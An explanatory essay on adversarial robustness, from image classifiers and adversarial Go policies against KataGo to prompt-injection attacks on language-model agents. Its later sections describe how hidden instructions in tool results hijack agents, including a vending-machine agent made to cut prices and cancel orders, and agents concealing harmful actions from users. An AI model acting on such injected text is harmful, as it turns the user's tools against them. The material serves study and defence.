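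Their argument concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. As in the study by Donhauser and colleagues, the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data. For example, if there are three inputs and the correct output is x₁ + x₃, the true weights are (1, 0, 1). If the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1, the shortest fit is (0, 0, 1), which correctly gives x₂ zero weight but misses the effect of x₁.

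Next, we add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The data don't show which of the first two inputs is responsible, so the shortest fit splits the weight equally between them, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1). This reduces the error on x₁ but introduces an error on x₂. If x₂ varies much more than x₁ in real data, the new error does more harm than the old one did. For example, if x₂ has variance 10 and x₁ has variance 1, the expected squared error rises from 1.00 to 2.75.

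Unlabelled inputs can undo the damage because they show how much each feature varies. The method, robust self-training, first uses ordinary training on the labelled data to produce a standard model, which labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. Adversarial training then uses both sets. In the example, the learner must still fit both labelled examples, but of the weights that fit, it picks those that keep predictions on unlabelled inputs closest to the standard model's. Changing the weight of x₂ would alter those predictions a lot, so x₁ gets most of the weight.

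| Training | Learned weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| One example | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| With the extra example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 |
| With the extra example and unlabelled inputs | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never has a higher clean error than the standard model, and its error under attack equals its clean error. They then tried it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 with 500,000 unlabelled images:

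| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images raised both the clean and robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network. They also raised the clean accuracy of the ordinarily trained network. With the extra images used for both, the gap in clean accuracy shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6. Comparing against the first row, where ordinary training did not use those images, would understate the remaining gap as 3.4 points. The robust accuracies were measured with a 20-step gradient attack and are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them.

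The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When the attacker rotated and shifted the images instead of altering pixel values, adversarial training reached 95.0% clean accuracy even without unlabelled images, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training.

If lack of data causes the gap, more labelled images should close it too. In Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap shrank as the training set grew. But *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that additional data can also widen the difference between robust and standard models. Raghunathan and colleagues cite parallel work that may reconcile the two findings. In that work, the gap first grows with more data and then vanishes if the attacker is weak, but persists even with unlimited data if the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer.

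### Synthetic images and their limits

Developers can generate training images when they run out of real photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 300 million synthetic images to train the network that now leads the CIFAR-10 list. Its boundary error is about 20 points, half that of the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. They trained another network only on synthetic images, and it still reached 93.3% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

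To plan these runs, the team first trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images each. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The fitted constants α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, and better images lower E.

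According to the scaling law, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget and was trained on too few images. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder. Some of the progress therefore came from better dividing computation between network size and training images.

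The law also implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but the predicted growth is so slow that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem soon.

To find out why a limit might exist, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. On average, they got about 64% right. Assuming they would also have recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The attack had turned 39% of these into convincing pictures of something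 else, and most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network.

The study is small, and the viewers knew its purpose. They also misclassified some of the same images before the attack, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The study still weakens the argument from human vision, which Raghunathan and colleagues share with Nakkiran. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 fool people too. Without the invalid images, their network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the estimated human figure is 96.5%, so most of the gap between them remains.

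### Combining two classifiers

Instead of training one network to be both accurate and robust, a developer can combine an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, take a weighted average of the probabilities that the two networks assign to each class:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × ordinary + α × robust

In this method, the ordinary network assigns all its probability to its first choice. When the two networks disagree, the robust network's choice wins only if the robust network gives it a probability that exceeds the one it gives the ordinary network's choice by more than (1 − α)/α, where α is the robust network's weight in the mixture. If α were below one half, the difference would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so the mixture would be as easy to fool as the ordinary network.

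With α = 0.6, the threshold is 0.67. In one example, an attacker makes the ordinary network answer "dog" for a picture of a cat, but the robust network gives "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.05. The mixture gives "cat" 0.54 and "dog" 0.43, so it answers correctly. In another, the picture is an unaltered dog. The ordinary network answers "dog", but the robust network wrongly gives "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.40. The mixture gives "dog" 0.64 and "cat" 0.30, so it is again correct.

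The mixture works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Bai, Zhou and colleagues widen this difference by transforming the robust network's scores using a function with three adjustable parameters. Neither network needs retraining. The mixture loses some robustness because an attacker only has to reduce the robust network's lead below the threshold, rather than change its answer.

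On CIFAR-100, the mixture has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 7.9 points higher than that of the leading single network, and its robust accuracy is 0.9 points lower. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method that trains an extra network to control the mixing, reaches 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy.

The trade-off is less favourable on other benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy, 1.5 points higher than the leading single network, and 69.71% robust accuracy, 4.0 points lower. On ImageNet, it has 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS runs two networks on every image, which adds computation to each prediction, but the developer can adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy after training.

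## Go programs that gain strength and a new architecture

The board game Go tests robustness without a perturbation budget. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying every empty point next to it. An attacker can only make legal moves and cannot alter the position that a Go program receives, so it has to steer the game into positions that the program misjudges.

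In Go, strength against ordinary opponents corresponds to clean accuracy, because it averages over the positions that normally arise. Players measure it with Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. Robust accuracy corresponds to the program's win rate against its most successful possible opponent. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to compute this win rate, so researchers train an opponent to beat one particular program. As with image classifiers, a failed attack does not prove that the program is robust.

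The rules of Go don't force a trade-off between average strength and worst-case performance. White usually gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, which rules out draws, so one side can always force a win with perfect play. From a winning position, a perfect player would beat a professional or an eccentric beginner. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues has no counterpart in Go, but it is still unclear whether training that produces great average strength also removes the worst failures.

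### Self-play

KataGo, developed mainly by David Wu, is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, the program uses these outputs to explore a tree of possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

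KataGo learns by self-play, playing millions of games against itself. Its network learns to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search preferred. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better games to learn from.

Self-play can leave a network with exploitable weaknesses even though, as in adversarial training, the opponent is always trying to win. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice both sides tend to play the same way. If neither ever builds a certain kind of position, training doesn't correct the network's misjudgment of it.

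### An adversary that novices can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate its target. In its tree search, it used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies. An attacker must therefore be able to run that network on any position, but does not need to see its weights.

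An untrained adversary loses almost every game to KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it was playing the latest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost every game against the patched program, so they trained a second one, which exploited a more serious flaw. The table shows the second adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo.

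| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, above about 128 visits, better than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

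The adversary plays Go badly. It ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team also beat it. The adversary loses to novices but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no single rating scale can represent their relative strengths.

The adversary wins by exploiting KataGo's misjudgment of groups that form a ring. It places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, and a person who had played for a few months might find such a move. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring and the game.

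People can learn the attack from game records. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on the server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them.

### How much search helps

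Wang and colleagues tested whether more search corrects the misjudgment. They took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and returned to the last position in each game that it could still have won. KataGo found a winning move in five of these positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

The adversary partly made up for this by setting its traps further ahead. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after the decisive mistake. For a more fully trained adversary facing 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

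### Training against the attack

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from hand-built positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

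In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks that had received more of this training. They also tested repeated adversarial training and a different kind of network. The table gives the adversaries' win rates and the defending program's visits per move.

| Defence | Earlier attack | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
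| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | A few per cent | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The December 2023 network also had a flaw unrelated to rings. Another new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo needed to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade it, so a group the adversary had seemed to lose survived.

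KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the ring attack's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the two-stone attack's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older adversary to the May 2024 network using 293 GPU-days (days of computing on a single graphics processor). That was less than 1% of the computation used to train the KataGo network, or 9% if one counts all the adversary's earlier training. The new attack used a larger, oblong ring. A person would defend against it in the same way as before, but KataGo's defence did not extend to it.

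For repeated adversarial training, the researchers alternated between improving the defender and improving the attacker. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It soon beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defence. After nine rounds, the researchers trained one more adversary, which produced the results in the table.

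This defence also took away some of the program's ordinary strength. At 4,096 visits, the final program was 107 Elo points weaker than the KataGo network it started from and lost 66% of games to it. The researchers also simplified other parts of KataGo's training, so the games against adversaries may not explain the whole loss. KataGo's official networks, which started well under 1% of their games from ring positions, kept getting stronger.

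Some versions of the defender looked robust only because their attackers had stalled. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own targets, but the final adversary beat every version. Two other, separately trained adversaries won 81% and 91% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. A tester who had only those two might have concluded that the program was safe with moderate search.

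*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with other agents that learn by trial and error. In a test of six defences against 432 attackers, the attack settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another, so testers had to tune them to each defence.

### Replacing the convolutions

The programs that lost to the ring attack all appeared to use convolutional networks, in which small windows of weights slide across the board. David Wu proposed that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group will survive, and that the rule fails on large rings. A vision transformer instead uses attention, which lets every part of the board exchange information with every other part within one layer. If the local windows caused the flaw, a transformer might avoid it.

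Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer by self-play, using none of KataGo's games. Given the same computation per move, it was weaker than a convolutional network. But with 65,536 visits it played at about the level of the best professionals, and it won two of three games against professional players.

The original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although it had trained only against convolutional networks. After further training, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also used a ring attack to beat the transformer, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat.

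The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board. If sixteen layers were too few to analyse a whole board, it should have coped better on small boards. On an 11-by-11 board, the researchers built a ring position that Black was winning, but the transformer with 512 visits gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2%.

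The transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it gained strength. The researchers twice switched to a larger, untrained network during training. Vulnerability dropped each time, then rose quickly as the new network learned from earlier games. A convolutional network trained for comparison also became stronger and more vulnerable.

These measurements use a fixed attack developed against a strong KataGo network, so they may miss other faults in weaker players. Wang and colleagues found such a fault in a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training. Playing without search, it lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. The latest network did much better against such crude opponents. KataGo thus became less vulnerable to one kind of attack as it grew stronger, but remained almost defenceless against another.

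### Architecture, training data or self-play

The transformer was also vulnerable, so the flaw does not depend on convolutions, but architecture may still affect its severity. At the same playing strength, the transformer was slightly less vulnerable to the original adversary than the convolutional network trained for comparison.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, placed transformer blocks between convolutional ones. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' adversary, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 70.4% for a purely convolutional network and 23.9% for the combined one. The combined network was also stronger in ordinary play, winning 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional one. Because the attack test used recorded games, it did not measure how the network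 would fare against an adversary trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also resisted the old attack until the adversary adapted.

Self-play cannot be the only cause of the flaw. The networks that Ju and colleagues tested on rings had learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, and *Beyond the Board*, an account of their work, also mentions the strategic dynamics of Go itself.

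Large, contested rings are rare in normal play, so human games and self-play games probably both contain few of them. That would explain why both kinds of training leave networks unable to judge them. The shortage of examples is only part of the explanation, though, because defenders trained on thousands of games against ring attacks learned to handle the rings they had met but not the next variety. The networks seem to learn particular shapes rather than the general rule a person would learn.

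A more direct test of self-play would keep the same network but train it against a varied population of opponents, an approach that both Wang's and Tseng's teams suggest. Such opponents might build positions that a copy of the program never would.

KataGo has since adopted transformers itself. According to *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the new networks play significantly better with the same number of visits and at nearly the same speed. Attackers would have to train new adversaries against these networks to find out whether the transformers evaluate rings any better.

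### Limits of the Go results

These attacks took a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues used 2,223 GPU-days to train their ring adversary. They estimated that this was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, while Tseng and colleagues later put it at 10%. The adversary made little progress for a few hundred of those GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Adapting it to the transformer took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. Including its earlier training, the adversary took more than four times as much computation as the transformer.

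An attacker with limited resources might therefore fail to find an attack. But once someone has found one, others can copy it with little effort. Pelrine imitated the oblong-ring attack and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

The original adversary did not win with the ring attack on boards smaller than 12 by 12. KataGo plays close to perfectly on the smallest boards, which leaves an opponent little to exploit. The programs in these experiments also did not learn during play, whereas a person who had lost several rings would probably start to protect them.

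The rules of Go also determine exactly who won, and an expert can often identify the move that lost the game. This avoids the disputes that can arise with altered photographs over whether an attack changed the correct answer. A program can also generate as many correctly scored games as its developers have the computing power to run. Most tasks, including much of the work people give to language-model agents, lack these advantages.

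## Language-model agents that gain ability and tools

A language model learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it search the web, read a user's email, edit files or make payments. The model writes a tool call, and a surrounding program called the harness runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step.

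A language-model agent receives the user's request and the results of its tools in the same stream of text, sometimes with images. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. An agent that follows them uses the user's tools on the attacker's behalf. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent as its user and tries to override the developer's instructions.

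For agents, the equivalent of clean accuracy is task success, the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody has tampered with the material it reads. Unlike an attacked image classifier, which is either right or wrong, an agent can complete the user's task and carry out the attacker's instructions in the same run. The closest equivalent of robust accuracy would be the share of tasks that the agent completes without carrying out the attacker's instructions, whatever the attacker writes, but testers usually report task success and attack success separately.

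In attacks on language-model agents, the text that the attacker controls takes the place of the perturbation budget. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker built at OpenAI that may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, sometimes with restrictions on the length or format of its text. Such a budget limits where the attacker can write, but barely restricts how far the new text may depart from the old.

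Margin has no agreed equivalent for language-model agents because no measure of distance between texts matches their effect on an agent. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while adding a page of padding may change nothing. An agent can also respond differently to the same text on different runs, so the boundary isn't fixed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, repeated successful attacks on the same models and found that many no longer worked.

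Testers often count attempts instead. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Anthropic's model performed on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, while ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two rates would be 38% and 99%. Either some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, or later attempts are too similar to earlier ones to add much. We therefore can't infer much about the worst case from a single-attempt success rate, just as we can't infer much about the other margins from robust accuracy at one budget.

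### Tools as channels and as actions

Tools that read give an attacker more ways to get text to an agent, and tools that act increase the harm that text can cause. An agent that only reads a calendar gives an attacker little to abuse. If it can also search the web, anyone who publishes a page may be able to reach it, and if it can send email, injected text can make it send the calendar to a stranger. An agent with two channels and four harmful actions has up to eight combinations to defend against, and a third channel raises the maximum to twelve.

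An agent that ignored a new tool would be no more vulnerable than before, like the spam filter that could ignore its eleventh word, but it would also gain nothing from the tool. An agent cannot benefit from a web page without reading it, and some of the instructions it reads are useful, such as those in a project's setup guide. Following instructions found in files therefore resembles a non-robust feature, because it raises task success on ordinary material but an attacker can turn it against the user.

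Wallace and colleagues tested their attacker on an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent chatted with customers, set prices and ordered stock. After practising in a simulation, the attacker got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false metadata that made its message appear to come from an administrator. Each action relied on an ability the agent needed for its normal work.

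An agent's vulnerability can depend as much on the type of input as on the model. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, where the agent works from what is on the screen, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

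Agents that use graphical interfaces are not always the most vulnerable. Across the models that Dziemian and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded more often on agents with specialised tools (4.82% of attempts) than on agents that used graphical interfaces (3.13%) or coding agents (2.51%). The scenarios differed along with the tools, so these figures do not isolate the effect of either.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, held the model, task and attack constant and changed the harness. Their main tests used Mini-SWE-Agent, an existing harness whose only tool is a command line, which the agent can use to read files, install software and contact other computers. They took attacks that had succeeded there and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents with more structured tools. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Some of that drop would be expected even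 in the same harness, because attacks do not work every time and the researchers repeated only successful ones. The commercial harnesses may also differ in ways other than their tools.

### A public competition

Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved specialised tools, 15 code and 8 a computer screen. Participants saw the conversation so far, knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take, and wrote text for one marked place, such as the body of an email. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

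In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. In one scenario, a user asked about urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times and found working attacks on every model. Counting every trial message, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging, 12.8% succeeded. At least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main-round scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

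The researchers compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relationship or a weak positive one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, vulnerability fell as ability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its vulnerability more than its general ability does.

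Effort was uneven because participants chose their own targets and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks were not clearly more successful against models with more attackers.

The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning for all but three models, one of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear which way this biased the comparison. When the team repeated a sample of successful attacks, 30% worked against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent with safeguards, the attack success rate was 0.5% with reasoning and zero without it.

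The repeated attacks also showed that an attack that succeeds against a robust model is likely to work against other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. No attack that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked against Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attack texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. By contrast, most adversarial examples for the image classifiers that Su and colleagues compared worked only within one architecture family.

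### Longer tasks at a command line

Nguyen and colleagues tested agents on 40 longer jobs, such as finding faults in software or setting up a server. They planted 56 kinds of malicious instruction in files, program output and other material the agents would encounter. Unlike the competition's participants, they did not rewrite each attack until it worked. Across 19 models and 26,220 attacked runs without defences, a language-model judge found that attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates between 3.2% and 41.9%.

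The results for OpenAI's models show no steady trend:

| Model | Task success, no attack | Attack success | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 87.8% |

GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as required steps in the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. Someone who checked only whether the job was finished would have missed most of these failures.

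The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. That figure leaves out three models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Measuring ability by task success without an attack allows both to be included and gives a correlation of about 0.07 across 18 models.

Attack success correlated more strongly, at about 0.50, with the number of steps a model usually took when nobody attacked it. But for any given model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack. The correlation may therefore reflect some other difference between models, rather than longer runs giving injected text more chances to work.

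Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, only because a spending limit cut its runs short. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the same model succeeded in 50.7% of attempts in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, tended to miss successful attacks that human reviewers recognised, so the true average success rate may be higher than 19.6%.

### When more capable models were easier to attack

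Early tests often found that more capable models were easier to hijack. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of everyday tasks involving email, banking and travel, was one of them. Weak models sometimes tried to follow the injected instructions but failed, just as they failed at the user's task. Attack success is the product of two probabilities:

attack success = P(agent adopts the instruction) × P(agent completes it, once adopted)

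Suppose a weak model tries to follow 60% of injected instructions and completes 30% of those, which gives an attack success rate of 18%. A stronger model that tries just as often but completes 95% has a rate of 57%. If security training cuts the share of injected instructions that the stronger model tries to follow to 3%, its attack success rate falls to about 3%.

The INFUSE results show signs of the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues used both the judge and automatic checks for concrete evidence of harm, such as altered credentials. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judge found that attacks had influenced 16.8% of runs, but the checks found evidence of harm in only 7.5%. For GPT-5, the figures were 26.3% and 25.8%. The judge and the checks do not always flag the same runs, so comparing their figures gives only a rough measure of how often each model completed an attack that had influenced it.

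Recent results on a version of AgentDojo look quite different from those of 2024. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with ten other open-weight models. Reflection ran the tests in its own harness with one fixed message that posed as the user. It then repeated them with a short policy in the agent's instructions, telling it to treat tool results as data and never as new instructions. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

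| Model | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Attack success with policy | Effect of policy on task success, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 93.8% | 90.9% | 0.0% | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 91.8% | 88.9% | 0.0% | −2.1 |
| Beam | 3.1% | 87.6% | 86.9% | 0.3% | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 0.5% | +2.0 |
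| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 83.5% | 51.2% | 1.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 75.3% | 62.9% | 5.2% | −1.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 60.8% | 50.1% | 0.3% | −4.1 |

The models that complete the most tasks are now among the hardest to hijack with this message. Nemotron is the exception, and Reflection attributes its low attack success partly to its failure to act at all. Across all eleven models, the correlation between task success without an attack and attack success is −0.31. Without Nemotron it is −0.84, although much of that correlation comes from Inkling and GPT-OSS.

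The attack message comes from AgentDojo itself, so developers have had ample time to train against it. An attacker who adapts does better. Gray Swan tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injection attempts rarely succeeded, but Reflection acknowledges that a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios.

### Training against an automated attacker

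OpenAI's method resembles adversarial training for image classifiers, except that a second language model, GPT-Red, generates the attacks instead of PGD. GPT-Red receives a task and a place where it may insert text. It can try drafts on the defending model and see the responses before it submits a final one. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid injection works, while the defender earns one for ignoring the injection and finishing the original task. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then updates both models.

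The reward for finishing the task discourages the defender from becoming robust by doing nothing, much as the clean-accuracy term does in TRADES. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow range of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders at once.

Self-play, in which both sides learn, gave faster improvement and higher final robustness to new direct injections than training against attackers that did not learn. This comparison is better evidence for the effect of training than a comparison of finished models, which differ in many other ways.

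OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had been trained to prioritize developers' instructions over users', but not against a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition dataset, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success.

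GPT-Red is a harder test than those human attacks because it found more working attacks than the human participants had in the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 defending. Dziemian and colleagues call the participants' success rates an upper bound because participants knew more than real attackers usually would, but a more skilful attacker can exceed that bound. Against GPT-5.6, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts.

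TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026 for the three versions of the model. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time, so indirect attacks remain the harder problem.

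GPT-Red learned to attack models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 to withstand its attacks. GPT-Red can still refine its drafts against GPT-5.6, but an attacker trained from the start to beat GPT-5.6 would be a stronger test. In Go, for example, Tseng and colleagues' new adversaries repeatedly beat programs that had learned to stop the old ones. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and whole types of task that they had left out of its training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

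### What protection costs in task success

Changing an agent's instructions is the defence that takes the least effort. Nguyen and colleagues tested several defences on tasks and attacks to which agents were especially vulnerable. Explicit warnings against injected instructions reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. Marking the start and end of all outside material reduced it by 32.5 percentage points. Separate models that screen text for harmful content helped less, leaving attack success at about 44%.

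With the warnings, task success rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model. A defence can raise task success by keeping an agent from being distracted, or lower it by making the agent ignore material it needs.

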